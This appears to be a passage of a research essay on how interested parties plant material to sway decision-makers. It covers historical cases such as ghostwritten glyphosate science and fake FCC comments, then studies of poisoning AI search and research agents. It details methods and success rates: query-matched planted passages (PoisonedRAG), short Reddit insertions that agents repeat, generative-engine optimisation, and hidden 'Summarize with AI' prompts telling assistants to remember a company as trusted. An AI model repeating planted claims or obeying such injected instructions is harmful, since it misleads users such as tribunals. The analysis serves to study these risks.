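Dellarocas found that manipulation can make a forum less informative or more informative, depending on which firms manipulate more. For example, two weedkillers might have honest ratings that would average 6 and 7 out of 10. If the worse firm adds 1.5 points of fake praise and the better firm adds 0.5, both end up at 7.5 and readers can't tell from the ratings which product is better. If the better firm adds 1.5 and the worse one 0.5, the ratings become 6.5 and 8.5. The gap doubles, so readers who know how much inflation to expect can tell the products apart more easily.

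The firm that gains more from an extra fake post, after its cost, manipulates more. Using a model in which prices carry information, Aköz and colleagues find that this can be the firm with the better product or the one with the worse. At a high price, buyers need strong evidence before they will pay, and a good product is more likely to be close to convincing them, so its maker gains more from manipulation. At a low price, the bad product's maker gains more. In a rival model, from Mayzlin's *Promotional Chat on the Internet* (2006), the maker of the weaker product spends more. Liu, Sambamurthy and Hu (2011) examined book reviews on Amazon and Barnes & Noble, and their results suggest that manipulation falls as true quality rises, which is the pattern that makes reviews less useful.

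The weedkiller dispute probably follows that pattern too. A company whose product is harmless can expect the lung scans to help it, so it needs a friendly forum less than a company whose product does damage.

Still, an innocent company may feel it has to join in. If readers assume that every maker inflates its rating by one point, an honest firm with a true rating of 7 looks like a 6. Dellarocas called this a "rat race". He showed that when honest opinions are precise enough, firms of every quality would be better off if none could manipulate the forum, but each has to keep paying to manipulate it because the others might do the same.

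### What changes when the reader is an AI system

Readers in Dellarocas's model discount praise by about the right amount, but an AI research agent may not discount it at all. In 404 Media's *How Brands Use Reddit to Poison AI Search*, Tingwei Zhang said that the systems the Cornell Tech team studied trust a random Reddit comment almost as much as a government website, because nobody has instructed them not to. Zhang acknowledged that more advanced reasoning models might weigh their sources better.

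An assistant that takes praise at face value would rate the two weedkillers 6.5 and 8.5 in the better of the two cases above. A shopper would still pick the right one. But the tribunal has to decide whether one of them damaged people's lungs, and a rating that is a point and a half too high is misleading for that purpose.

In these models, a firm pays to raise the average impression readers take from a forum, so a larger shift costs more. Spending and effect are also less closely linked with a research agent, because a single sentence can be enough to sway it. Harold Triedman, another member of the Cornell Tech team, told 404 Media that a passage tends to be especially persuasive to language models if it closely resembles the search question. If so, one well-aimed comment could have more effect than a hundred vague ones, and the honest majority in a thread might protect a research agent less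 than it would protect Dellarocas's readers.

Dellarocas's finding that every firm would prefer a world without manipulation depends on good honest information. In a data void there is hardly any, so there may be no honest majority, and whoever publishes first could gain a great deal. A mistake in the tribunal's summary could also affect all 400 claims, whereas shoppers who misjudge a forum each make their own bad purchase.

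### Litigants, firms, industries and states

The table below compares the likely campaigners. The entries are judgments about incentives and don't measure how often each group has run a campaign.

| Campaigner | Stake | Time horizon | Deniability | Exposure to sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-off litigant | One case, $5,000 in the example | Until the ruling | Weak, since few others have a motive | High, because the whole claim is at risk |
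| Firm with many cases | $2 million in the example | Years | Moderate, especially if an agency does the posting | High, because it has assets, a brand and other cases to lose |
| Industry | The combined stakes of its members | Decades | Strong, since any member could be responsible | Spread over all members, including innocent ones |
| State | Often impossible to price | Decades | Strong, with its own infrastructure and intermediaries | Low, unless it is a party to the case |
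| Bettor | Whatever the bettor chooses to stake | Days to months | Strong if betting is anonymous | Low if nobody can identify the bettor |

States are the hardest to fit into the formula, because a government may care more about a border or its reputation than about any sum of money. They are also hard to observe. Anton Dek, one of the Cambridge researchers, said state actors often use their own closed infrastructure, though he suspects they outsource some work to smaller vendors. The Cambridge team found that the price of verifying a fake account rose by an average of 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp in the 30 days before national elections, a sign of political demand. It found no link between prices and elections on Facebook or Instagram, where an account registered in one country can easily post about another's election.

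Bettors are unusual because they can choose V. Someone who plans to plant a story can first buy a larger position, limited mainly by how much other people will bet against it. They may not need to fool the resolver, since they can sell as soon as the story moves the odds. Alethea's *Manufactured Odds* (2026) describes a market on whether Tim Cook would leave as head of Apple, with $683,000 in total trading. It counts about 1,600 posts alleging his departure in the months before Apple announced it. The rumour turned out to be true, and Alethea, which sells monitoring of such risks, does not claim that the bets caused the posts.

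An industry with a lot at stake may still struggle to fund a manipulation campaign, because each company would rather let the others pay. Cheap campaigns remove this obstacle. Suppose five companies sell weedkillers with the same active ingredient, and a campaign defending the ingredient would save each of them $400,000. If the campaign costs $500,000, no company will pay for it alone, although together they would come out $1.5 million ahead. Galanter, drawing on the economist Mancur Olson, pointed out that repeat players are usually few, which should make it easier for them to cooperate. Five companies with a trade association can split a bill more easily than 400 gardeners can. But if the campaign costs $30,000, the companies don't need to cooperate, because any one of them would gain by paying for all of it.

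A campaign that backfires also harms people who had no part in it. 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* reports that moderators of a forum for biohackers, people who experiment with improving their own bodies, banned new posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy. They blamed companies that had been covertly promoting these products to influence chatbots. The ban stopped firms that had done nothing wrong and ordinary users from posting about the subject. Suspicion can spread on less evidence. eMarketer reports that moderators of a jewellery forum warned members to look out for disguised marketing after a jewellery retailer advertised for a "Reddit strategy manager".

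If the weedkiller company were exposed as the source of its comments, the tribunal might well distrust every favourable comment about any brand, including those from gardeners who really had sprayed for fifteen years without health problems. The company would bear only part of that harm, so its estimate of S leaves out the losses to competitors and honest users.

The people who decide to run a campaign may not bear even the company's share. Galanter observed that organisations act through individuals with their own interests, and cited insurance staff who took large claims to trial because settling, though better for the company, would have put their careers at risk. A manager at the weedkiller company might likewise want a campaign to show that the marketing department was doing something about the lawsuits. The public relations agency earns its fee even if d turns out to be zero.

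## Did interested parties plant material for decision-makers before AI?

Companies have paid for scientific papers that judges and regulators would read, and for millions of public comments that officials might count. Most known cases came to light through lawsuits, official investigations and journalism. The record is fairly good on who paid and what they bought, but poor on whether any decision changed.

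### Research for the courtroom

Georgia-Pacific used to sell a plasterboard joint compound containing asbestos. In 2005, facing asbestos lawsuits, it paid for research to help its defence, which led to eight published studies. *Matter of New York City Asbestos Litigation* (Andrias, 2013), a New York appeal court ruling, describes their purpose as casting doubt on whether chrysotile, a common form of asbestos, can cause cancer.

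The papers generally disclosed Georgia-Pacific's funding, but not how closely the company had supervised the work. Its director of toxicology, Stewart Holm, co-authored nearly all the studies while reporting to the company's own lawyers. None of the papers disclosed that those lawyers helped review the manuscripts. Two papers falsely stated that Georgia-Pacific had taken no part in designing the study, analysing the data or preparing the manuscript. The lead author of several others, David Bernstein, worked for the company by the hour and later became one of its expert witnesses.

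Georgia-Pacific told the court that it planned to use the published results in litigation. When the claimants' lawyers asked for the underlying documents, the company claimed legal privilege. The appeal court upheld an order to hand over the raw data. It also allowed a private review of the company's internal communications to see whether they had furthered a fraud. The court held that the company could not use the studies to its advantage by "seeding the scientific literature" and then use privilege to withhold the data.

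The court ruled only on documents. It did not find that anyone had committed fraud or decide any of the claims, so the ruling leaves open whether any jury relied on the studies. In court papers quoted by the Center for Public Integrity (2013), the company said that it had disclosed its role and that independent scientists had reviewed the work. But a peer reviewer sees only the manuscript and has no way of knowing whether a lawyer has already reviewed it.

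A court that knows who paid for research can refuse to use it. In *Exxon Shipping v. Baker*, the US Supreme Court had to decide whether Exxon should pay $2.5 billion for the 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill in punitive damages, which are awarded on top of compensation to punish the defendant. Exxon had helped fund academic research on how unpredictable such awards are. Mauro (2008) reports in *Souter Causes Stir With Footnote in 'Exxon' Case* that Justice David Souter, writing for the Court, mentioned this research in a footnote, gave Exxon's funding as a reason for caution and wrote, "we decline to rely on it".

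Exxon won anyway. *The Lessons of the Supreme Court’s Recent Decision Granting a Huge Victory* (Sebok, 2008) reports that the Court cut the award to $507 million. The footnote can't settle whether Exxon wasted its money on the research, because a study may influence judges who read it but leave it out of their opinion. The justices might have ruled the same way if the research had never existed. They might also have picked up the idea that awards are unpredictable from a debate that Exxon had paid to expand.

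### The glyphosate paper

The best-documented case in regulation involves Roundup, a weedkiller whose active ingredient was glyphosate. Monsanto, which Bayer bought in 2018, developed it. In 2000 the journal *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* published a review by three outside scientists, Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro, who concluded that Roundup posed no health risk to people.

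In 2017, a lawsuit by people with non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, a blood cancer, made Monsanto's internal emails public. Retraction Watch's *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (2025) quotes one in which an employee suggested that Monsanto could save money on a new paper by doing the writing itself, and outside scientists "would just edit & sign their names so to speak". The employee added that Monsanto had handled the 2000 review this way.

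The journal retracted the review only in November 2025. Martin van den Berg, one of its editors-in-chief, said no complaint had reached him until that summer, when Alexander Kaurov, a researcher in New Zealand, and Naomi Oreskes, a historian of science at Harvard, asked for a retraction. The editors then finished their investigation in a month. Bayer denies that Monsanto's staff were authors and points out that the paper's acknowledgements thanked them for scientific support.

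*The Impact of a Ghostwritten Paper on the Fate of Glyphosate* (Undark, 2025) summarises Kaurov and Oreskes's work tracing where the review was cited and used. The review was among the most cited 0.1% of academic papers on glyphosate, and very few of the papers citing it mentioned its origins. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and New Zealand's health service cited it without a warning even after the emails came out. In 2011 the Canadian Forest Service used it to answer a question about whether glyphosate causes cancer.

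The review was also cited in Wikipedia's articles on Roundup and similar products. Several editors tried to add a note about the ghostwriting, but more senior editors kept it out. Editors defended the citation by saying that the review had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal and had not been retracted. A forum moderator might delete the contented gardener's comment as an advertisement, but Wikipedia's preference for peer-reviewed sources favoured the review. Kaurov and Oreskes note that AI models train on Wikipedia, but they traced citations and edits and did not test whether the review had changed any model's answers.

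In *Retraction of the Landmark Glyphosate Safety Publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro* (2026), Borgert, Abdollahi and 64 other researchers say they think the publication did not change what regulators decided. They say modern regulators examine the underlying studies themselves, and that the European Food Safety Authority found in 2017 that ghostwriting would not have altered its assessment. They call for the journal to reverse the retraction, arguing that the notice identified no scientific flaw. New Zealand's food regulator likewise told RNZ (2025) that the retraction would not influence its decisions.

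This argument is reasonable for agencies that go back to the data, but weaker for bodies that relied on the review itself, as the Canadian Forest Service did. The editorial also relies on a 2015 review led by Helmut Greim, who signed the editorial. The publisher is now investigating that review too, along with a 2013 paper by Larry Kier and David Kirkland, according to Retraction Watch's *Publisher investigating two more papers on glyphosate safety over ghostwriting claims* (2026). Kirkland denies that anyone ghostwrote the 2013 paper, and one of Greim's co-authors stands by the 2015 review.

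The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) cited both papers in 2018 and maintains that glyphosate is unlikely to cause cancer in people. SEJ's *EPA Relied on Roundup Study After Learning Monsanto Was a “Ghost Writer”* (2026), a summary of a Mother Jones investigation, describes an internal memo showing that the agency had known for nearly a decade that Monsanto wrote the 2013 paper, yet the agency told nobody and kept relying on the paper.

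In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 7–2 against John Durnell, a Missouri man with lymphoma who had sued Monsanto for selling Roundup without a cancer warning. Democracy Now!'s *Bayer/Monsanto Wins Roundup Case as Supreme Court Blocks Suit* (2026) explains that he lost because the EPA had found no cancer risk. In it, the reporter Nate Halverson argues that ghostwritten science entered the Court's decision through that finding.

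Halverson may be right about the route, and a closed record would not block it, because a court that defers to an agency's finding indirectly relies on whatever the agency read. But the disputed papers changed the outcome only if the EPA would have reached a different conclusion without them, and nobody has shown that it would have. *EPA and HHS Teaming Up on Expanded Review of Glyphosate Weedkiller Safety* (Gillam, 2026) reports that US officials announced a wider scientific review of glyphosate in September 2026.

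### Comments by the million

Monsanto's method was to put respected names on a document. Other campaigns have supplied a crowd.

In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all websites alike, and asked for public comments. It received more than 22 million. The New York Attorney General investigated and reported in May 2021 that nearly 18 million were fake. Today's General Counsel's *AG Report* (2021) notes that both sides had fakes, including 8.5 million in favour of repeal from a campaign funded by the broadband industry.

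That campaign cost $4.2 million, or about fifty cents a comment. The money went through Broadband for America, a non-profit whose members included AT&T and Comcast. It hired marketing firms to recruit real supporters with gift cards and prize draws. Common Dreams' *New York AG Reveals Telecom Giants Funded Secret Campaign* (2021) quotes the Attorney General's finding that nearly all of these firms instead "simply fabricated consumers' responses". Half a million fake letters also went to Congress.

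Three of the marketing firms, Fluent, Opt-Intelligence and React2Media, agreed to pay $4.4 million in penalties and surrendered profits. The broadband companies paid no penalty. Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign* explains that investigators found no evidence that the companies knew directly of the fraud, although the companies had ignored warning signs. Using an intermediary can leave whoever pays for such a campaign with little or no legal penalty if it is exposed.

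The FCC voted 3–2 for repeal in December 2017. Its chairman had favoured repeal all along, so the comments can hardly have persuaded him. The Attorney General's report describes the more modest benefit of giving the agency "cover" for its decision.

Many of these fake comments were crude, including at least ten submitted under the name Elvis Presley. One large campaign used software that assembled sentences from interchangeable phrases. A sentence with eight slots and three options for each has 3⁸, or 6,561, versions, but they all share the same structure, which researchers later used to find the comments.

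In October 2019, a federal website was taking comments on Idaho's plan to change Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. In *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites*, Max Weiss, a Harvard undergraduate, describes how he adapted the smallest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, using 18,896 comments on similar plans in other states. He read about 2,000 of the comments it generated, kept the best 1,001 and had a program submit them over four days. They made up 55.3% of the 1,810 comments the site received.

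Weiss then showed a mixture of his comments and other people's to 108 online workers who had passed a screening test. They classified 49.63% correctly, about as well as guessing. The workers weren't Medicaid officials, and Weiss had removed the incoherent comments by hand, so the model's raw output would have been easier to spot. He told the agency what he had done and withdrew every comment once the consultation closed, so his experiment could not measure their effect on a decision. It does show that machine-written comments could be submitted and pass as human in 2019.

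Idaho's consultation was easy to dominate because so few people took part, much like a data void, and the same is probably true of most local consultations. In June 2025 the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for about 17 million people around Los Angeles, voted on a plan to phase out gas furnaces and water heaters. It received more than 20,000 emails opposing the plan, which was unusually many for the agency but only about one for every 850 residents. A Los Angeles Times investigation, republished by Government Technology, traced the emails to CiviClick, a company that sells an AI-powered platform for advocacy campaigns. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, took credit for the campaign. It was still not known in February 2026 who had paid for it, according to CleanTechnica's *Advocates Call on California Attorney General, LA District Attorney to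 Investigate AI* (2026).

The evidence that the emails were fake is limited. Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* reports that the agency contacted about 175 of the supposed senders. Five replied, and three of them said they had not written the emails. Five replies are too few to estimate how many of the 20,000 emails were fake. The agency also did not establish that AI had written the emails. Officials in North Carolina became suspicious of similar emails supporting a gas pipeline, and there have been allegations that the air regulator in the San Francisco Bay Area received invented comments.

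The Southern California board rejected the plan by 7 votes to 5, so one changed vote would have produced a tie. According to *Planning Magazine*, the emails swayed the board, but members gave other reasons. In the Orange County Board of Supervisors' *The People finally win with latest AQMD ruling*, directors who sit on the board cite the cost to households and the more than 250 people who spoke against the plan. Floodlight's *California board hits pause on plan to phase out gas appliances* adds worries about the electricity grid. A member who mentions cost may have got the argument from the emails, a speaker or a plumber's price quote, and the vote alone doesn't show which.

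### Late exposure

The table compares the date of each decision with the date when outsiders learned who was behind the material.

| Material | Published or sent | Decision | When its backing became known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia-Pacific's studies | From 2008 | Asbestos claims over many years | Funding on publication; the lawyers' role by 2011 |
| Exxon-funded research | Before the ruling | June 2008 | Before the ruling |
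| Glyphosate review | 2000 | Many, over 25 years | 2017, with the retraction in 2025 |
| Net-neutrality comments | 2017 | December 2017 | Attorney General's full account in May 2021 |
| Southern California emails | By June 2025 | June 2025 | Vendor and consultant by February 2026; funder still unknown then |

The Exxon case is the only one in which the decision-maker clearly knew about the funding in time to discount the material. Exposure years later hurts a campaigner less, because the ruling or the repeal is already in place. Health agencies and Wikipedia continued to cite the glyphosate review even after the emails of 2017.

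Georgia-Pacific's supervision and Monsanto's emails came to light because opposing lawyers could demand internal documents. If the weedkiller claimants sued in an American court, they could likewise demand the public relations agency's invoices, but they would first need some reason to suspect the gardener. A forum moderator or an AI assistant reading the thread cannot demand such documents.

### Reasons and head counts

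Agencies that have to consider public comments don't have to follow the majority, and the FCC's net-neutrality vote suggests that the number of comments on each side can matter little. Weiss cites analyses that found about 800,000 comments likely to be unique and authentic. By some estimates, more than 99% of these supported net neutrality. The FCC repealed it anyway, so it probably would have done the same without the 8.5 million fake comments.

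None of these cases has a comparison group, so they can't show what officials would have done without the planted material. A randomised trial of Wikipedia articles and Irish judges could show this for one kind of text. Still, a fake crowd probably has less influence on officials who must answer arguments than on officials who want to know which side is more popular. Ten thousand copies of an argument are no harder to answer than one, and a sound argument remains sound if a machine wrote it. Courts had blocked Medicaid plans like Idaho's in three states because officials had paid too little attention to comments explaining how the plans undermined the programme's purpose.

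Invented experience is harder to deal with. One of Weiss's machine-written comments was written as if by a social worker who had spent more than 35 years helping Idaho families and had seen many of them lose their medication. An official who ignores the number of comments and looks only for useful evidence might well pick that one, and might pick the contented gardener's too.

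## How little planted text changes what an AI system reports?

The effect of planted text is easier to study in AI systems than in the net-neutrality vote, which nobody can rerun without the fake comments. A researcher can ask an AI system the same question with and without the planted text and compare the answers. In such experiments, a few sentences have often been enough to change an answer, provided that the system retrieved them.

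### Five passages among millions

In an early study, *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) attacked ordinary retrieval-augmented generation. In their main test, the software picked five passages for each question from a fixed collection of 2,681,468 Wikipedia passages and gave them to a language model.

The researchers took 100 factual questions, chose a wrong answer to each, and planted five passages per question in the collection. Their standard example is "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?", with "Tim Cook" as the wrong answer. The model gave the chosen wrong answer 97% of the time. Without the planted passages, it answered 70% of the questions correctly.

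A planted passage must resemble the question closely enough for the software to retrieve it, and it must then lead the model to the chosen answer. Zou and colleagues gave each passage one part for each purpose and also tested the parts separately. The software always retrieved passages that only matched the question, but they produced the wrong answer 3% of the time. Passages that only made the false claim were about half of the five passages retrieved, and they produced the wrong answer 69% of the time. The contented gardener's comment is more like these, since it makes a claim and has nothing added to match a search.

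The result is less surprising than the size of the collection suggests. The model received only five passages from the collection of 2.7 million, and on average 4.8 of those five were planted, so it had almost no honest text to compare them with. A tribunal that read five letters about the weedkiller, nearly all from the company's agency, would probably be misled too. But an attack may not need to supply most of the passages the model receives. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes a later attack that adds only one text per question and still manipulates answers on several datasets.

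Zou and colleagues assumed that the attacker could add text to the collection. This is plausible for Wikipedia, for which they cite a conservative estimate that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of the documents in a dataset. It is much less plausible for a law firm's files or a court's own database, where the attacker would probably need an insider.

### Pages that keep coming back

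Zhang and colleagues at Cornell Tech dropped that assumption and looked for pages that anyone can write on and that research agents keep retrieving. They put 176 questions to three open-source agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. The questions covered 11 topics, including brunch in Detroit, antivirus software and how to cancel Amazon Prime. Each topic had one to three starting questions, each with ten rewordings.

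User-generated content made up 17% to 23% of the pages the agents retrieved. More than half of it came from Reddit. Wikipedia and four other platforms together supplied less than a tenth.

The team measured how often a page came back within a topic:

recurrence = questions for which the agent retrieves the page ÷ all questions in the topic

A thread retrieved for four of eleven questions scores 0.36, and the YouTube video retrieved for all eleven scores 1. STORM retrieved 163 user-written pages for at least two questions in the same topic, Co-STORM 54 and OmniThink 40. STORM and Co-STORM shared 37 of these pages, so a single comment could reach users of both. A high score means that the agent keeps fetching the page, though it may still ignore it.

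To test the effect of planted text, the team placed software between the agents and their search results. When a search returned a chosen page, the software added a short promotion for an invented product before the agent saw the page. The software did nothing if the search didn't return that page, and it never changed the live web.

In the main tests, the agents saw only the short preview shown with a search result. The preview was typically about 25 words long, and the software added about 13 more. One addition included the words "NorthStar Roadside offers faster, user-friendly roadside assistance in Minneapolis."

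### Exposure, citation and mention

The table shows what happened when the team altered one page per topic. Exposure means a search returned the altered text to the agent. Citation means the report cited the altered page, and mention means the report named the invented product. The last two columns count only the runs with exposure.

| Agent | Exposure | Citation | Mention | Citation if exposed | Mention if exposed |
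|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 60.6% | 30.7% | 100% | 50.6% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 55.2% | 37.1% | 72.5% | 48.6% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 34.4% | 21.7% | 60.0% | 37.8% |

Reports named the product only in runs exposed to the planted text, so the overall mention rate is the exposure rate multiplied by the mention rate among exposed runs. For Co-STORM, 60.6% × 50.6% gives 30.7%. The 38–51% range in the study's abstract, described there as the share of reports that cite the planted text, is the mention rate among exposed runs. Across all runs, 22–37% of reports named the product.

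The team also tried full Reddit threads, typically about 1,000 words long, with about 130 planted words at the end. It altered three pages per topic. The planted text made up 0.5–3.9% of everything the agents retrieved, yet 30–53% of the exposed reports named the product. That was only 9 to 12 percentage points lower than when the team altered three previews, so the honest comments in a thread gave little protection.

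On the topic of cancelling Comcast's Xfinity service, eight planted words usually got the page cited, but the report often didn't name the product. A single sentence of about 20 words brought Co-STORM and STORM close to their highest mention rates, and 130 words did no better.

The topic mattered more. STORM named the invented roadside company in every exposed report but never named "BananaCoin", an invented cryptocurrency. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the model was less likely to accept claims about an unknown currency than about an unknown towing service. Each topic had only 11 to 33 questions, so these comparisons are rough. For weight-loss supplements, searches never returned the altered page, probably because they led to health authorities and similar sites.

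Some test conditions favoured the attacker. The team chose its target pages after seeing what the agents retrieved, while an outsider could only estimate this by running searches. The team also added words straight to the preview, whereas a real search engine might show a different part of the thread. No moderator had a chance to delete the text. But the team put its text at the bottom of full threads, where an agent is less likely to read it, and a real campaign could buy votes to move a comment up. The simple filters the team tried did not reliably catch the planted text.

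### Supplements and commercial systems

The team tested only Co-STORM on 460 supplement questions, which came from Reddit posts about compounds with little good evidence behind them. Co-STORM retrieved the altered text in 99 runs. It cited the text in 97 of those and named the invented compound in 46, which is 10% of all reports and 46% of the runs that retrieved the text. When it retrieved the text, Co-STORM was almost as easy to influence as in the main test. The overall rate was lower because the questions were more varied and led to the same page less often.

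A mention can be fairly weak. In one published example, the report said that some disappointed users had switched to treatments like the invented compound "for better results in energy and recovery", but it did not tell the reader to take it. A mention this weak may be enough for the weedkiller company, such as a sentence saying that some gardeners report no problems after years of use.

The three agents all ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model that was already old in 2026, and the attack may work differently on the commercial systems a tribunal is more likely to use. The team could not change what OpenAI's or Google's servers retrieve, so it could have tested the attack on those systems only by posting false text publicly, which it considered unethical. Instead, it checked which pages the systems' reports cited. Gemini Deep Research cited 102 user-written pages for more than one question in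 a topic, including a video about cancelling Xfinity that it cited 19 times. Planted text could therefore often reach Gemini, but whether Gemini would repeat it is unknown.

Other researchers have tested commercial systems with pages they controlled. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026), a survey of 45 studies, describes an experiment in which Nestaas and colleagues used manipulated text to raise the recommendation rate for an invented camera from 34.0% to 59.4%. The AI systems they tested have since changed.

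### Does writing for AI systems work?

In *GEO*, Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023) named generative engine optimisation and ran the first large experiment on it. For each question, they gave GPT-3.5 the text of the top five Google results and had it write an answer with citations. They then rewrote one of the five pages and asked the question again, testing nine kinds of rewriting, such as adding statistics or simplifying the language.

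The main measure was the share of the answer's words credited to a page, with words near the start counting for more. Five pages were available as sources for each answer, so an average page would score about 20%. An unaltered page scored 19.3%.

| Change to the page | Share of the answer |
|---|---|
| None | 19.3% |
| Quotations added | 27.2% |
| Statistics added | 25.2% |
| Sources cited | 24.6% |
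| More authoritative tone | 21.3% |
| Search keywords repeated | 17.7% |

The rise from 19.3% to 27.2% is a gain of 41% and the main basis for the claim that optimisation can increase visibility by "up to 40%". Adding statistics helped more on questions about law and government than in any other category. But the method did not ensure that the additions were true. In one example, the rewritten page credited a figure on Swiss chocolate consumption to a survey by "The International Chocolate Consumption Research Group", and the page's visibility more than doubled.

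Marketers often present the 40% figure as a general promise about ChatGPT, as Martinez points out. In the experiment, the page was already one of the five that the model would read. The survey separates the steps with a simple formula:

chance of citation = chance that the assistant searches × chance that the search returns the page × chance that the assistant then cites it

Aggarwal and colleagues changed only the last of these. In a Swiss study that Martinez cites, ChatGPT did not search the web in 57.8% of runs, so rewriting would not have helped in those runs.

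Later tests were less encouraging for marketers. *C-SEO Bench* (2025) found most of the methods largely ineffective. Martinez reports that only three of the 54 combinations of method and subject area in its main experiment brought a significant improvement. Moving a page higher in the list that the model reads helped much more. The gains also shrank as more sites adopted the same methods, much as the weedkiller company and the claimants cancel each other out when both campaign. Changes that help a page once the model reads it can also make the page harder to find. In SAGEO Arena, a benchmark that included the search stage, with 171,003 documents, rewriting the body of a page made it about 9% less likely to reach the top 20 results and 6% less likely to earn a citation.

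The newest test, *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026), used real web pages and current chatbots. The researchers published product pages for 80 invented brands. Each brand had six descriptions of the same product, one plain and five rewritten by different optimisation methods. The researchers asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok to rank the six. If wording made no difference, each version would come first about 17% of the time. The version rewritten with CORE, a method that repeatedly revises a text based on how a model ranks it, came first 76% of the time on ChatGPT, 68% on Grok and 66% on Gemini. CORE had an advantage on ChatGPT because its last rounds of revision used ChatGPT's own rankings.

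CORE's success varied with the order of the pages and with the model. On ChatGPT, it won 74% of the time with the pages listed in one order and 94% with the order reversed. On Gemini, it won only 24% and 29% of the time with the same two orders. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, which read the text directly instead of on the web, usually put CORE's version last and most often put the plain one first. A company that tuned its comments for one model could therefore hurt itself if the tribunal used another. As in the earlier experiments, the researchers told the chatbots where to look, so they did not test whether a chatbot would have found the pages by itself.

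### Hot dogs, brands and Google's response

Thomas Germain's hot-dog page, which he described for the BBC in February 2026, did test this, because Google's AI and ChatGPT had to find it themselves. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* reports that the page took about 20 minutes to make, and that its subject was an ideal data void because Google's data shows practically no searches for it.

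Germain also published a page about invented traffic police officers who were good at hula-hooping. When a Scientific American presenter searched for the subject while interviewing him, Google's AI summary named two of the officers, including "Officer Maria 'The Spinner' Rodriguez". Two joke pages are too few to estimate a success rate, and nobody had published a true account of either subject to contradict them. Germain expects AI systems to do well on a question about Plato's main ideas, because countless sources give the same answer. The weedkiller falls between these cases, because scientists may have studied its active ingredient for decades, while only a few dozen people have written about the brand.

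Some companies use the same approach on serious subjects. Germain says he found AI answers about a medical product that relied on a fake study its maker had put online. He also cites research finding that in about 44% of searches for the best product of some kind, ChatGPT cited a company's own blog post that ranked the company first.

Good measurements of brand campaigns on Reddit are scarce. It is fairly clear why agencies choose the site. An industry analysis of more than four billion citations, quoted by Zhang and colleagues, found that ChatGPT, Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity cited it more than any other. But the evidence that such campaigns work comes mostly from marketers' anecdotes and case studies, which can be misleading. Martinez describes a website where some pages were rewritten for AI systems. Visits from ChatGPT then rose 5.7-fold, but visits to the unchanged pages also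 rose 3.5-fold because more people were using ChatGPT. After allowing for that growth, researchers estimated that the rewriting had increased visits by a factor of 1.8, and one of their checks suggested that even this increase might be due to chance.

Some companies have planted instructions for AI assistants instead of trying to persuade them. Search Engine Journal reports that Microsoft found 50 such attempts by 31 companies in February 2026, hidden behind website buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking the button opened an assistant and asked it to summarise the page and remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant complied, a law clerk who clicked once might get slanted answers in later, unrelated research.

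PPC Land (2026) reports that Google changed its spam policy on May 15, 2026, to say that it covers AI answers in Google's search results. Google says this only clarified rules it already enforced. It may lower a site that breaks the policy in its results or remove it. This threatens someone like Germain, who published on his own website. It threatens the weedkiller company less, because the comment is on somebody else's forum and Google is unlikely to remove a whole gardening forum over it. Google also prohibits publishing on another site to exploit that site's reputation, but lists forums and comment sections as acceptable. The policy covers only Google Search, so it doesn't bind other companies' assistants.

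### Which source does a model prefer?

The tribunal's assistant may find both the gardener's comment and a medical study that supports the opposite conclusion. In 2024, Alexander Wan, Eric Wallace and Dan Klein examined how models choose between conflicting sources by changing features of the text and comparing the results. According to Martinez's summary, the models strongly favoured passages that addressed the question directly, often over passages with signs of credibility such as scientific references or a neutral tone.

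A later experiment used 252,000 trials on six models to test which source a model cites first. Relevance to the question and position in the list mattered most. Recent dates and explicit prices also helped, but formatting made little difference.

Aggarwal and colleagues found that references and quotations helped a page, but they measured how much of an answer the page supplied. Wan, Wallace and Klein measured which side the model's answer took, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. An answer can quote a page at length and still reject its claims. Quotations and figures are easy for a model to copy, which could increase a page's share of the answer without making the answer more likely to agree with the page.

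If a tribunal member asks whether people get a cough from the weedkiller, the gardener's comment gives an answer in the same everyday words. A toxicology paper on rats inhaling the active ingredient is better evidence but matches the question's wording less closely, so a model that favours close matches might give it too little weight. No one has tested which of these two texts a model would favour. Kong and colleagues' results show that wording can still sway current chatbots, but all six versions of each product had the same specifications, so the wording did not have to outweigh strong contrary evidence.

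### From products to legal questions

None of the 11 topics in the Cornell Tech study was legal. Most were about choosing a product or service, and answers to such questions may be unusually easy to manipulate. A report on brunch in Detroit can add a seventh restaurant without contradicting the six it already lists. But if a claimant asks whether the deadline for suing has passed, the answer is yes or no, so a planted passage has to displace the correct answer. Zou and colleagues did this for simple factual questions by supplying nearly everything the model read, and the later one-text attack suggests that less can be enough. Neither study tested a disputed point of law.

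Legal research also relies on sources that outsiders can't write. A company cannot post a judgment in a court's database or add a clause to a statute, and an invented precedent on a blog is easy to check. Legal commentary is more exposed to planted text because anyone can publish it. These experiments suggest that a planted text needs to answer the question directly and have few competing sources that a model can read, and the free blog post on the French budget met both conditions.

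Many disputes, however, depend on factual questions much like those in these studies, such as whether a builder has a good reputation or whether gardeners usually wear masks. The product experiments are probably a fair guide to how an AI agent would handle such questions if it searched the open web. The tribunal member who asks what users think of the weedkiller is asking almost exactly what the Cornell Tech team tested. If the question is whether the company had a legal duty to warn users, a good research tool should rely mainly on statutes and judgments, so the gardener's comment is much less likely to matter.

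## Can mass publishing change what models say?

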